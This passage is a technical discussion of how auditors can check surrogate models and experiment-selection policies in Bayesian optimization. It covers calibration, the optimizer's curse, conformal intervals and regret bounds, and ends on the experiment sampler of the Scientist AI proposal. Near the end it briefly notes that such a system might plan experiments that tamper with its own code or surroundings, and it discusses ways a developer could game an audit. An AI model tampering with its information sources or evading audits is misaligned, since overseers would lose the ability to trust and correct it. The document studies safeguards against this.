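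In a later version, *Online Calibrated and Conformal Prediction Improves Bayesian Optimization*, Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov (2024) make a narrower claim: among surrogates with the same proper score, calibrated ones are preferable. They also introduce a correction that guarantees long-run calibration on any sequence of experiments, including one the policy chose. The gap between stated and observed frequencies shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T rounds. The guarantee is useful to someone who needs intervals with accurate coverage, but it holds however uninformative the surrogate is, as with Foster and Vohra's ignorant forecaster.

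Other results are also mixed. Stanton et al. (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets*, made prediction intervals more reliable at the points the search chose. In many cases this did not slow the search, which is a weaker result than speeding it up. *Graph-Based Bayesian Optimization for Quantum Circuit Architecture Search with Uncertainty Calibrated Surrogates* (2025) reports that batches with better-calibrated uncertainty did better under expected improvement, though other differences between the batches could also explain this. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (2026) addresses overconfidence near the current best point by giving each measurement less weight when the surrogate updates. The paper cautions that less overconfident predictions don't automatically improve the search.

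### When worse-calibrated surrogates find better results

The July 2026 study by Lee and colleagues found that worse-calibrated surrogates tended to end with lower regret. It tested 15 surrogates on nine problems, with 20 runs each, and combined many cheap measurements with a few expensive, accurate ones. Four surrogates were Gaussian processes, and the other eleven were pairs of neural networks, one trained on the cheap data and the other trained to correct it using the accurate data. Calibration error and final regret were negatively correlated on every problem, with correlations ranging from −0.08 for organic solar-cell materials to −0.88 for porous crystals. On the crystals, the standard Gaussian process ended with a regret of 6.55, compared with 0.41 for the best pair of networks.

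The study's design explains much of this pattern. In the main runs, the networks' policy chose the candidate with the best predicted mean regardless of differences in uncertainty, so the networks' calibration could not have affected the choice of experiments. The calibration figures also describe forecasts of the less accurate measurements, while regret depends only on the accurate ones.

The networks also could not forecast a standard deviation much below that of the whole data set, because Lee and colleagues rescaled the data to have a standard deviation of about 1 and fixed the noise variance in the forecasts at 1. The more accurate a network's means became, the more underconfident its forecasts had to be, and this alone could make calibration error and regret move in opposite directions.

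Log loss might have given a different result. When the standard deviations are nearly constant, it ranks surrogates by their squared error, so a network with better means scores better even if it is badly underconfident. Lee and colleagues computed log loss and sharpness (how narrow the forecasts are) for every surrogate, but they report correlations with regret only for calibration error. The study shows that calibration error was a poor guide to search performance on these problems, but it doesn't show whether log loss was a better one.

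Lee and colleagues also varied the policy while keeping the surrogate fixed. On the crystals, switching the Gaussian process from expected improvement to the highest-ranked mean barely changed its regret, from 6.60 to 6.71, so the quality of its means was evidently the problem. Using a network's standard deviations in expected improvement raised its regret from 0.88 to 6.13.

But on two other chemistry problems, all eleven networks did better when the policy used their uncertainty through Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible set of outcomes from the surrogate and runs the candidate with the best outcome in that set. So even with the same surrogates, whether uncertainty helps depends on the problem and the policy. All these runs replayed existing data, so the result still needs confirming in a working laboratory.

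### Surrogates trained to search well

Since prediction quality is such a loose guide to search performance, a developer might train the surrogate for search performance directly. Iwata did this with a Gaussian process whose measure of similarity between candidates comes from a neural network. The usual way to fit such a model is to maximize the marginal likelihood, the density it gives to all the measured values together. By the chain rule of probability,

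−ln p(y₁, …, yₙ) = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

so the usual method minimizes the total log loss of predicting each value from the ones before it. Iwata's method instead adjusts the network to reduce cumulative regret on training problems, passing the training signal back through the acquisition function and the Gaussian process.

Iwata also trained the same kind of model by marginal likelihood, so the experiment compares training for log loss with training for regret. The task was to find which of 500 documents was most similar to an unknown target, using ten queries. The documents came from three collections: news stories, research papers and university web pages. The surrogate trained for regret had the lowest average gap on all three, with each of three acquisition functions. Its advantage came mainly early in the search, when few documents had been evaluated, and almost disappeared later.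 Training for regret took five to seven times as long.

This kind of training can make the forecasts less honest. In two of the three acquisition functions, the weight on the standard deviation was fixed, so training could change how much the search explored only by changing the forecasts. It would probably make the standard deviations too small, since two of the surrogates tested by Foldager and colleagues searched best with standard deviations smaller than good calibration required. Training also doesn't penalize errors that leave the ranking unchanged, such as adding 10 to every mean under the upper confidence bound, so they can persist. Iwata doesn't report log loss or calibration for the trained surrogate, so it isn't clear how far its forecasts moved from honest ones.

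*GPU Forecasters* (2026) uses a language model to predict how much faster a rewritten program will run on a graphics processor. Rewarding only correct predictions during training made the model's stated confidence less reliable. Adding Brier's penalty to the training objective reversed this, and higher confidence again went with smaller errors almost throughout.

A search then used the model trained with Brier's penalty to screen four times as many candidate programs, and measured only the quarter that the model ranked highest. This matched or beat a search without a surrogate on four of six tasks, often with far fewer measurements, and fell 5% and 7% short on the other two. The surrogate was useful, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from calibrated confidence and how much from good ranking. The paper also reports that a training loss that accounts for how far apart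 the predicted speed categories are didn't, by itself, improve the ranking of candidates.

An auditor can still compute the log loss of a surrogate trained for regret, but a poor score is hard to interpret. The forecasts might all be 10 points too high, which could be harmless, or the surrogate might contain little information about the chemistry. The auditor can separate these cases by using some held-out reactions to estimate a simple correction and others to score the corrected forecasts. If the corrected forecasts score well, the surrogate did contain information about the chemistry.

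The developer could instead train a second surrogate to minimize log loss and submit that one to the audit. Its forecasts might be excellent, but the program would still use the first, unaudited surrogate to choose experiments.

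## Do held-out scores still apply to the experiments a policy picks?

Even if the developer submits the right surrogate to the audit, its held-out score is only an average over the test reactions. If the auditor drew those reactions at random from 1,000 candidates, the score measures how good the forecasts are for a typical candidate. But the policy picks candidates with unusually high forecasts or unusually large uncertainty, and the surrogate may be much less reliable for them.

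Covariate shift is a change in the inputs a model is applied to, while the relationship between inputs and results stays the same. Here the mix of reactions changes while the chemistry stays the same. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift when the model itself causes the change. A scientist fits a model to randomly collected data, and the model then determines how likely each new input is to be picked. The forecast and the pick therefore depend on the same measurements, including their errors. If a lucky measurement makes the surrogate overestimate a ligand, it also makes the policy more likely to pick a reaction with that ligand.

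### The candidate with the highest forecast

Suppose 100 candidates all have a true value of 0. The surrogate's predicted mean for each candidate is therefore all error, and we draw it independently from a standard normal distribution. The surrogate's predicted standard deviation is always 1. On a random candidate, the surrogate is perfectly calibrated. Its 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time, and its log loss averages 0.92 + 0.50 = 1.42, where the second term is half the average squared error.

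The policy, however, runs the candidate with the highest mean. (Because all the standard deviations are equal, expected improvement and the upper confidence bound would pick the same one.) The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, and its square averages 6.47. So the forecast overshoots by about two and a half standard deviations, and the log loss averages 0.92 + 3.24, or about 4.2. The more candidates the policy can choose from, the worse this gets:

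| Candidates | Average overshoot at the top | Average log loss there | 95% interval contains the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 95% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 78% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.2 | almost never |

This is the optimizer's curse, a name that *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) credits to Smith and Winkler in 2006. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its size when someone picks the best-looking of K options. Leaving aside errors that all the options share, it is

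average overshoot = (1 − h²) · σ · κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the estimates, κ is the average highest value among K standard normal draws, and h² is the fraction of the estimates' variance that comes from real differences between the options. In the example h² is 0 and σ is 1, so the overshoot is simply κ.

Even a single candidate can produce an overshoot if the chemist runs it only when the forecast is favorable. The same paper considers an unbiased estimate of a change whose true effect is one standard deviation below zero. When the estimate is above zero, it exceeds the truth by 1.53 standard deviations on average.

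### Why the right prior would prevent it

The surrogate in the example has no predictive skill, so an auditor who compared it with a constant forecast would reject it. A more realistic surrogate can pass that test and still overshoot. Suppose the candidates' true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the chemist has one estimate of each, with an independent error of standard deviation 1.

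A Bayesian starts from a prior, a distribution for the true values before seeing any data. With the correct prior, she halves every estimate and states a standard deviation of 0.71. The highest of the 100 estimates averages 3.55, so her forecast for that candidate averages 1.77, and so does its true value. She needs no correction for the policy having picked the highest estimate, because the pick depends only on data her forecast already uses.

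Now suppose she wrongly believes that the true values have a standard deviation of 2. She then keeps 80% of each estimate and states a standard deviation of 0.89.

| Assumed spread of true values | Log loss, random candidate | Log loss, top candidate | Average overshoot at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.85 | 1.06 |

The mistaken surrogate looks fine in a random audit. It beats the best constant forecast, which scores 1.42, and its typical error of 0.82 is smaller than the 0.89 it predicts, so an auditor would call it slightly underconfident. But at the top candidate, its prediction is too high by about 1.2 of its predicted standard deviations.

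The Bayesian answer therefore depends on the prior, which the audit is meant to check. A Gaussian process's prior includes its baseline, its noise level and how quickly yields change with conditions. The chemist sets or fits all of these with little data. Stanton et al. conclude that a misspecified model combined with this shift can make Bayesian intervals unreliable where the search concentrates.

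### Failures that held-out tests missed

*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested optimizers and AI agents on designing aircraft wings. A learned surrogate estimates a wing's lift-to-drag ratio in about a second, while the full simulation takes about 30 processor-core hours on average and often returns no result. *WingBench* trained three simple models on 4,544 earlier designs to predict which wings would fail. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a failing wing as riskier than a successful one, and guessing would score 0.5.

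In ordinary held-out tests, the models scored 0.65 to 0.71. On 3,840 wings that optimizers had proposed, they scored between 0.41 and 0.75, depending on the model and the required lift. At the lowest lift, the three models scored 0.41, 0.50 and 0.52, no better than guessing. When Yang and colleagues instead held out the most unusual 15% of the earlier designs, the models scored 0.52 to 0.63, so deliberately testing on harder cases would have given some warning.

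One optimizer simulated the 32 wings that the surrogate ranked highest, without learning from the results. At the lowest lift, it found no valid wing in any of ten searches. A version that used the results to guide its later proposals found a valid wing in six of ten searches. The first optimizer's failures show that the surrogate led the search to designs whose high forecasts were hard to confirm. They don't prove that the wings were bad, since about a third of the shapes that failed at the first stage passed it under a different numerical setting.

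### Scoring forecasts as the search goes

The least expensive remedy is to score the surrogate only on reactions the policy picks, which requires no extra experiments. In each round, after the policy picks a reaction, the program records the surrogate's forecast of the yield where the developer can't alter it. The chemist then runs the reaction, and the auditor scores the forecast against the actual yield before the result joins the training data.

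The rounds aren't independent, because each pick depends on earlier results, but the auditor can still test the surrogate. If its forecasts are right given everything known so far, each round's error divided by the forecast standard deviation has mean 0 and variance 1, whatever rule the policy uses to pick experiments. Over n rounds, the average of these scaled errors has a standard deviation of 1/√n.

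Suppose the chemist in the first example runs the top three candidates without updating the surrogate's other forecasts between runs. The expected overshoots are about 2.5, 2.1 and 1.9. If the surrogate were right, the mean of the three would be that far above zero less than once in 10,000 times. So three chosen reactions can reveal an overshoot that the average error over all 100 candidates would hide.

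Comparing two surrogates this way is harder. If the first surrogate's forecasts determine the picks, the optimizer's curse affects only the first. An equally uninformed second surrogate with independent errors would average 1.42 on the same reactions, compared with 4.2 for the first. The auditor can make the comparison fairer by having both surrogates forecast every reaction and letting each determine half the picks.

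Measured yields have a similar problem, since the highest one in a campaign is partly due to lucky measurement error. *Improving Adaptive Seamless Designs through Bayesian optimization* (2021) recommends evaluating the chosen option again, independently, to get a fair estimate. For the chemist, that means running her best reaction again before she reports its yield.

### Reweighting the held-out reactions

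An auditor with many random held-out reactions can give more weight to those the policy would likely pick, using the same kind of probability ratio used to estimate one policy's value from another's records. *KMM-CP* (2026) gives the usual condition that the data used for checking must cover every region where the new inputs can fall. The policy must also choose partly at random, with known probabilities. If it always runs the top candidate, all the weight falls on that one reaction, which is probably not in the test set.

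When a policy's picks differ greatly from the held-out reactions, only a few of those reactions carry much weight in the score. Suppose the forecasts for the held-out reactions follow a standard normal distribution, and the policy picks each reaction with probability proportional to exp(λ × forecast). The forecasts for its picks then average λ standard deviations above the mean. With n held-out reactions, the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted reactions that would give about the same precision, is roughly n · exp(−λ²). For n = 1,000, that is 368 when λ = 1 and 18 when λ = 2. When λ = 3, the formula gives 0.1, and in practice one or two reactions determine almost the whole score.

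### Intervals that allow for the choice

Conformal prediction turns any surrogate's forecasts into intervals with guaranteed coverage, meaning they contain the measured value at least a stated fraction of the time. In the simplest version, the chemist sets aside 19 random reactions and records how far the surrogate's forecast missed each yield. For a new random reaction, she takes the forecast plus or minus the 18th smallest of the 19 misses. The new miss is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so the interval contains the yield at least 90% of the time. This holds however bad the surrogate is, though a bad one gives wide intervals.

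This reasoning fails when the policy picks the new reaction, because its miss no longer has an equal chance of taking each rank. Fannjiang and colleagues restore the guarantee for one round of selection with a procedure that tests each possible yield in turn:

1. Assume a value y for the new reaction's yield.
2. Leave out one training reaction, add the new reaction with yield y, and refit the surrogate.
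3. Record how far the refitted surrogate misses the reaction that was left out, and how likely a policy using that surrogate would have been to pick it.
4. Repeat this for every training reaction, and use the policy's probabilities, relative to those in the original random sample, as weights on the misses.
5. Keep y in the interval if the original surrogate's miss for the new reaction, |y − forecast|, is no larger than the weighted 90% point of all the misses, including this one.

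The weights change with y because a different yield would have produced a different surrogate and so a different policy. The guarantee holds for any surrogate, provided that the policy's probabilities are known and the policy picks only experiments that the random sample could have included.

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. Other researchers had measured all 8,192 combinations of those differences, so the true result of every pick was known. The team trained the surrogate on 96, 192 or 384 random sequences, then used it to pick one new sequence, with a stronger or weaker preference for high forecasts. Across 2,000 trials per setting, coverage for blue fluorescence was at most 92.4% against a target of 90%, so the intervals were hardly wider than they had to be. But with little data and a strong preference for high forecasts,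 many of them contained the entire range of measured values.

They also used measurements of more than 8.5 million sequences for the protein shells of viruses that carry gene therapies. Coverage stayed close to 90% at all seven strengths of preference, but at the strongest, more than 17% of the picked sequences had infinitely wide intervals. The coverage guarantee can therefore hold even when the intervals give no information about some of the chosen experiments, though the method does show which ones.

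A real search has many rounds, and each depends on all those before it. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) proves that suitable weights exist for any such process. Computing them exactly requires considering every order in which the data could have arisen, so the paper uses an approximation based on the last few rounds. In a five-round protein-design simulation, the one-round method lost coverage in rounds two to four, and the new method kept it. With a neural network and ten rounds, the versions based on the last three or four rounds also kept coverage, but their intervals were occasionally infinite.

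*Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) extended the approach from intervals to whole distributions, which can be scored with CRPS. In a simulation with a known shift, the 90% intervals from three methods covered 83 to 88% of outcomes without weights and 91 to 94% with estimated weights. Weighting improved the average CRPS by less than 4% for each method, so an auditor who looked only at CRPS could easily have missed the overconfidence. On the virus data, two of the three weighted methods could score slightly worse on CRPS at the strongest shift, where few sequences carried most of the weight.

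Choosing a policy by its intervals brings the original problem back. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who estimates the risk of many policies and picks the boldest one that looks safe will favor policies whose risk has been underestimated. Earlier guarantees covered only a policy fixed in advance. Their method starts from a policy already known to be acceptable and limits how many times more likely the new policy can make any choice than the original policy does. It raises this limit step by step and stops before the estimated risk plus a safety margin exceeds what the user accepts.

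They tested this on a simulated task in which many proposed sequences are infeasible. Without the limit, more than 80% of proposals were soon infeasible. With a tolerance somewhat above 60%, the search found slightly better sequences than it did without a limit, probably because it wasted fewer trials. The limit also keeps the policy near the data used to check it, but the guarantee is an average and doesn't cover each choice.

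### Errors that the search never finds

The policy chooses which of the surrogate's forecasts are tested, so scores from a search depend on the policy as well as the surrogate. The same surrogate will get excellent scores under a cautious policy that repeats small variations on known reactions, and worse scores under a bolder one. A developer could therefore get a good record by changing the policy.

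The surrogate's optimistic errors are also more likely to be corrected than its pessimistic ones. If it is too optimistic about a ligand, the policy soon runs a reaction with that ligand, and the disappointing yield corrects the forecast. But the policy may avoid a ligand for the whole campaign if the surrogate is too pessimistic about it, as in the earlier forecast of 0.05 for reaction A, while every recorded score looks good.

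The surrogate can also become less reliable in regions the search has moved away from. When Foldager and colleagues trained the Gaussian process mostly on points the search had picked, its calibration error on random test points was 0.017, compared with 0.003 when they trained it on random points. A held-out score from before the campaign may therefore be too favorable by the end, even for typical candidates.

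To find such errors, the chemist can select some experiments at random. Suppose she does this for ten of 100 reactions, randomly drawing both the reactions and the rounds in which to run them before the campaign starts. In each of those rounds, the surrogate forecasts the result, she runs the reaction, and the auditor scores the forecast. She then adds the result to the training data, so she still learns from it.

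These ten results describe the whole range of candidates, including parts the policy avoids, and they measure the surrogate as it is during the search. But ten is a small sample: if the difference from a baseline's score has a standard deviation of 0.80, as in the earlier audit, the interval is about ±0.51. Pooling the random reactions from eight similar campaigns would narrow it to ±0.18. If the surrogate is badly wrong about 5% of the candidates, ten random reactions have a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 95% chance would require 59.

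If the policy needs 20 of its own picks to reach a target yield, the chemist can expect to run about 22 reactions including the random ones, or slightly fewer if the random results improve the surrogate. The random runs can't replace scores at the chosen points, because in the example with 100 candidates the surrogate would look calibrated on a random sample.

A fixed share may not suit campaigns of different lengths. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies a harder setting, in which a system never sees the outcomes of the predictions it acts on and must use separate rounds for checking. Its method checks a fraction T^(−1/3) of T rounds on average, and the possible shortfall in coverage shrinks at the same rate. Ignoring constant factors, that is 1% of a million rounds, 10% of a thousand and about 22% of a hundred. The chemist sees the result of every reaction she runs,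 so she may need fewer checks. But the pattern suggests that a short laboratory campaign, which has the fewest experiments to spare, would have to use the largest share of them for checking.

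## Can a selection policy be audited before its results are in?

An auditor can make some checks on a selection policy without any results, such as recomputing its choices. This is the strongest objection to the claim that people can check predictions but not choices. How well the objection holds depends on what the auditor wants to know: whether the program followed its stated rule, whether the rule is good, or whether it serves an undisclosed purpose.

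### Recomputing a fixed rule

If the selection rule is a fixed formula, the auditor can determine whether the program followed it. In the earlier example, the expected improvement was 0.020 for candidate A and 0.004 for candidate B. If the program proposes B, it has not followed the expected-improvement rule, and the auditor can report this before anyone measures a yield.

To repeat the calculation, an auditor needs the data as they stood in that round, the fitted surrogate and all its settings, the full list of candidates, and the rule for breaking ties. This kind of audit therefore requires complete provenance, a full record of how each result came about, which King lists among the things that the development of AI scientists must include.

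If the chemist can vary a setting such as temperature continuously, the auditor has no finite list of candidates to check. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues note in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) that the upper confidence bound usually has several peaks, so finding the highest can be hard. The auditor can therefore only report how much higher the bound is at the best candidate he found than at the program's pick. A small gap probably means the program's search was imperfect.

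For a rule that chooses partly at random, such as Thompson sampling, the auditor also needs the random seed, the number that determines all the program's random draws. Someone must fix the seed in advance, or a developer could try different seeds until one selected a favored reaction. A reaction with a 5% chance per draw has a 64% chance of being selected at least once in twenty draws.

An even stricter check is possible when a chemist wants to learn about all the candidates, rather than find the best one, and always runs the most uncertain. In a Gaussian process with fixed settings, the standard deviations depend on which reactions she has run but not on their yields, so the program could publish its whole list before the first reaction. However, it would keep testing regions that the yields had already shown to be poor.

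The expected improvement formula leaves no room for a hidden purpose, but a developer can still steer its choices through its inputs. He could get the chemist to run B by raising B's predicted mean from 0.74 to about 0.77, but B's result would then fall short of its forecast by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. After four picks like this, the average error would be about three standard errors from zero.

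He would be safer lowering A's standard deviation from 0.10 to just under 0.05. This also puts B first, and because the chemist doesn't run A, no yield contradicts the false forecast. Only a random run of A could expose it. If he removes A from the candidate list instead, there is no false forecast to find.

Recomputing a choice also doesn't show that the rule is worth following, because a program that ran its candidate experiments in alphabetical order would pass this audit every time.

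### What can theory prove about a rule?

For some rules, there are proofs that limit the regret in advance. Srinivas and colleagues proved one for the upper confidence bound with a Gaussian process. In round t, the program runs the candidate with the highest value of

μₜ₋₁(x) + √βₜ · σₜ₋₁(x), with βₜ = 2 ln(|D| t² π² / 6δ)

Here |D| is the number of candidates and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, the cumulative regret after any number of rounds T satisfies

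R_T ≤ √(C · T · β_T · γ_T), with C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/s²)

where s² is the noise variance, in units that make the prior variance at most 1. The quantity γ_T is the most information that any T measurements could give about the unknown function.

The proof first shows that βₜ is large enough for every candidate's true value to lie within √βₜ standard deviations of its predicted mean, in every round, with probability at least 1 − δ. The program picks the candidate with the highest upper limit, so that limit is at least as high as the best candidate's true value. The picked candidate's true value is no lower than its lower limit. The regret in that round is therefore at most the width of the picked candidate's interval, 2√βₜ · σₜ₋₁(xₜ). The picked candidates' intervals can't stay wide for long, because measuring an uncertain candidate gives a lot of information and the total information gained over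 T rounds can't exceed γ_T.

For many common models of how yields vary with conditions, γ_T grows slowly enough that the average regret tends to zero. But the theorem assumes that the true function is a random draw from exactly the Gaussian process the program uses, and that the noise is normal with known variance.

Even when these assumptions hold, the guarantee is weak for a short campaign. Suppose a campaign runs 100 reactions with 1,000 candidates, δ = 0.05, a prior standard deviation of 15 percentage points and noise of about 2.4 points. Repeating a single reaction 100 times would give 4.1 nats of information, so γ₁₀₀ is at least that large. The theorem's limit on the average regret is therefore at least 28 percentage points, and a campaign could stay within it and still be useless to the chemist.

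The proven rule is also more conservative than the version that worked better in tests. In this campaign, its multiplier √βₜ rises from 4.6 in the first round to 6.3 in the hundredth. Srinivas and colleagues got better results on simulated functions after dividing βₜ by five, which would lower the multiplier here to between 2.0 and 2.8, but the theorem doesn't cover that change.

They also proved a bound for any function that is smooth enough by a stated measure, without assuming that the function is a random draw. This bound requires a much larger βₜ, which includes the term 300 γₜ ln³(t/δ). By the hundredth round of the same campaign, the multiplier would exceed 700, and the program would in effect run whichever candidate was most uncertain, regardless of its predicted yield.

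### When the model is wrong

*Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) studies the case where the true function differs by up to ε from the closest function the model allows. The usual intervals may then fail to contain the true values, which breaks the first step of the proof. In general, no algorithm can avoid regret that grows in proportion to ε · T. If ε is 2 percentage points, the average regret may stay around that size no matter how many reactions the chemist runs.

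Bogunovic and Krause offer two remedies. The first widens the intervals, but the user has to know ε. The second doesn't require knowing ε and runs in phases that double in length. In each phase, the program measures the most uncertain candidates, then discards those that look clearly worse than the rest. It may discard the best candidate, but Bogunovic and Krause prove that, with high probability, one nearly as good remains. Both methods have a penalty of order ε · T · √γ_T.

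Maran and Szepesvári (2026) removed the factor √γ_T, up to logarithmic terms, for models that meet some further conditions (*Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*). *Bayesian Optimization on Networks* (2025) extended the analysis of misspecified models to Thompson sampling.

Held-out scores don't give an auditor a reliable estimate of ε, because they are averages and ε is the worst error at any candidate. Maran and Szepesvári similarly note that a program searching for the best action must control its error at every point, while ordinary prediction often succeeds with a small average error. In the earlier example, one badly predicted reaction among 1,000 changes the average log loss by only 0.002 nats, but it could raise ε to several percentage points.

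The auditor can't confirm the regret bound during a real campaign either, because nobody knows the regret at that point. These theorems give him a reason to prefer the upper confidence bound policy to alphabetical order, but he can't use them to predict how well it will do in this laboratory.

### Information gain is a prediction about log loss

A policy that chooses experiments to test explanations usually ranks them by expected information gain. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, derived the measure from Claude Shannon's work on information and applied it to experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. For a hypothesis h and an experiment x with result y, it is

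EIG(x) = E[−ln p(h)] − E[−ln p(h | y, x)]

Both averages use the predictor's own probabilities. The first term is the expected log loss on the hypothesis before the result, and the second is the expected loss after it. Expected information gain is therefore the expected fall in log loss.

*Bayesian experimental design without posterior calculations* (2019) takes its decision theory from a 1979 paper by Bernardo. An experimenter chooses a design, sees the result and states a distribution for the unknown quantity, and a strictly proper scoring rule sets her reward. If the rule is log loss, the best design has the highest expected information gain. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) also starts from proper scoring rules.

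Suppose the chemist's reaction has stopped working, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that wet solvent is the cause. Her log loss on this hypothesis is 0.693 whether it is true or false. She believes that a moisture test is 90% accurate in both directions, so after the test she will give 90% to whichever answer it indicates. She expects a log loss of 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325, and so an information gain of 0.368. What she actually gets depends on the test's true accuracy:

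| True accuracy of the test | Average log loss after the test | Change from 0.693 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.325 | −0.368 |
| 80% | 0.545 | −0.148 |
| 70% | 0.764 | +0.071 |
| 60% | 0.984 | +0.291 |

If the test is less than about 73% accurate, she would have made better forecasts without it. Kong and Schoenebeck's proof about extra information doesn't apply here, because she misjudges the test.

A policy based on expected information gain therefore implies a claim that scoring can refute, provided someone later establishes whether each hypothesis was true. Suppose the auditor collects twenty such tests, each with a stated accuracy of 90%. Five or more will give wrong results only 4% of the time if that figure is right, but 95% of the time if the tests are really 60% accurate. Collecting twenty resolved hypotheses is far easier than running the hundreds of campaigns needed to compare two good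 policies.

But he has to score the forecasts against the truth, not just confirm that the uncertainty fell. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) distinguishes a model's estimate of how much its uncertainty will fall from the average fall that real data would produce. In the chemist's case the two are equal, because she ends up 90% sure whatever the test shows. Her uncertainty falls by the predicted amount even though her forecasts get worse.

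The false accuracy also affects which experiment she runs. If she had another test that she correctly believed to be 75% accurate, she would still run the moisture test, because the other test's expected gain would be lower, at 0.131. A policy that picks the experiment with the largest stated gain tends to pick ones whose accuracy it overstates (the optimizer's curse), so the auditor should score the experiments it chose.

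A policy can pass this audit and still choose badly. If it runs only weak tests but states their accuracy correctly, it will achieve every gain it predicts. The auditor can discover that a better test was available only by recomputing the ranking, and only if that test was on the list.

### Hypotheses that nobody resolves

Many hypotheses stay open for years. *Coherent dispersion criteria for optimal experimental design* (Dawid and Sebastiani, 1999) allows the unknown quantity to be a set of future measurements instead of a parameter in a theory. The chemist could use this idea by choosing experiments that should improve her forecasts for twenty held-out reactions. If the next experiment is expected to halve the variance of each forecast, their average log loss should fall by about 0.35. An auditor who holds the measured yields can check this straight away, although with only twenty reactions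 he may need several rounds to be sure.

An auditor must still accept someone's decision about what to measure and how to score it. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* pairs each scoring rule with its own measure of uncertainty. The best experiment under one rule can therefore differ from the best under another, even when every probability is correct.

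Suppose the chemist again starts from 50% and can run one of two tests. The first is 80% accurate. The second gives a conclusive answer 30% of the time and no information otherwise.

| Test | Expected fall in log loss | Expected fall in Brier's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate | 0.193 | 0.090 |
| Conclusive 30% of the time | 0.208 | 0.075 |

Log loss favors the test that is sometimes conclusive, because it gives more credit for reaching certainty, while Brier's rule favors the other test. She can't determine by measurement which rule to use, because the choice depends on what she wants the knowledge for.

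A series of experiments also has a partial guarantee. For a Gaussian process, always running the most uncertain candidate collects at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information that the best set of the same size would give. Srinivas and colleagues use this known result in their proofs. This information is calculated from the model, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the model.

### The experiment sampler in the Scientist AI proposal

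Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal, Scientist AI, relies on expected information gain. The system keeps a probability distribution over theories that could explain the data and proposes experiments that should help decide between them. Humans run or simulate the experiments, and the results go back into the data.

There are too many possible experiments to rank one by one, so a neural network generates them. Its developers would train it with generative flow networks (GFlowNets), a method that teaches a network to draw objects with probabilities that follow a given reward. Here the more informative experiments should come up more often. Because the information gain is expensive to compute each time, a second network learns to estimate it from simulated examples, in these steps:

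1. An exploratory version of the generator draws a candidate experiment.
2. The system draws a relevant theory from its distribution over theories.
3. It draws a result for the experiment, on the assumption that the theory is true.
4. It computes the target, ln[p(result | theory, experiment) / p(result | experiment)], from the predictor's probabilities.

In the moisture example, the result agrees with the drawn theory 90% of the time, and the target is then ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588. Otherwise, the target is ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.609. A network fitted by squared error would learn the average, 0.368, which is the expected information gain calculated earlier. No laboratory result enters the calculation, so the estimator will still learn 0.368 if the real test is only 60% accurate, and 0.368 will still be the correct value for its training task.

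This makes the proposal easier to audit than a policy trained on the results of whole campaigns. The auditor can draw 10,000 simulated results for one experiment, average the targets, and compare that average with the estimator's output. In the moisture example, the average gives the gain to within about 0.013. The auditor can also score the predictor's forecasts against the results of experiments that humans run and, where hypotheses are later resolved, check whether log loss fell as much as the system predicted.

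He can check the generator too, but the published description isn't precise enough for a strict test. If the probabilities were proportional to the gain, the generator should draw the moisture test 2.8 times as often as the test with 75% accuracy. But Bengio and colleagues say only that the probability should increase with the gain, so a generator that drew the moisture test 1% more often would also fit. The developer would have to state the exact function from gain to probability before the audit.

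A small bias is easy to detect in thousands of simulated proposals but almost impossible to detect in the few experiments a laboratory can run. Suppose one class of experiments should make up 10% of the proposals but makes up 12%. In 4,000 draws from the generator, the excess would be more than four standard errors. In 100 real experiments, the expected excess would be only two, well within chance. Even with enough draws, the auditor has to think of the right class to count.

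Finding out what the generator leaves out is harder. Nobody can list all the possible experiments, so nobody can show that the generator covers them. The auditor can write experiments of his own and ask for their estimated gain. If one has a high estimated gain but the generator almost never draws it, he has found a fault. He will still miss any omitted experiment that he doesn't think of himself.

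The same applies to the theories. If the reaction failed because someone mislabeled a bottle, and no theory in the system's distribution includes that possibility, then the estimator assigns no expected gain to checking the label. The system might never propose that check, even if the estimator and the generator both work as intended.

Expected information gain also does not account for danger, so Bengio and colleagues want a Scientist AI to screen the proposed experiments. It would estimate the probability that each experiment breaks a safety rule under any plausible reading of the rule, and reject any whose probability is above a threshold. If the predictor that estimates information gain also does the screening, an error about a reaction could make an experiment look both informative and safe. A separately trained predictor would be less likely to repeat the mistake.

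They also recognize that a system might plan experiments that tamper with the source of the information, for instance by altering its own code or surroundings. They propose excluding such experiments and treating the system's own computations as outside the hypothetical world it reasons about. Scoring rules don't determine which experiments count as tampering, so someone still has to decide.

### Partial checks on a learned policy

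A network trained on the results of whole campaigns, like MetaBO, is harder to audit. The auditor can rerun it with the same weights and inputs and confirm that it makes the same choice. This proves that the program used the intended network, but the selection rule is stated only as thousands of weights that the auditor can't interpret. Four further checks each help with part of this problem.

| Check | Did the program follow its rule? | Is the rule good? | Does it serve a hidden purpose? |
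|---|---|---|---|
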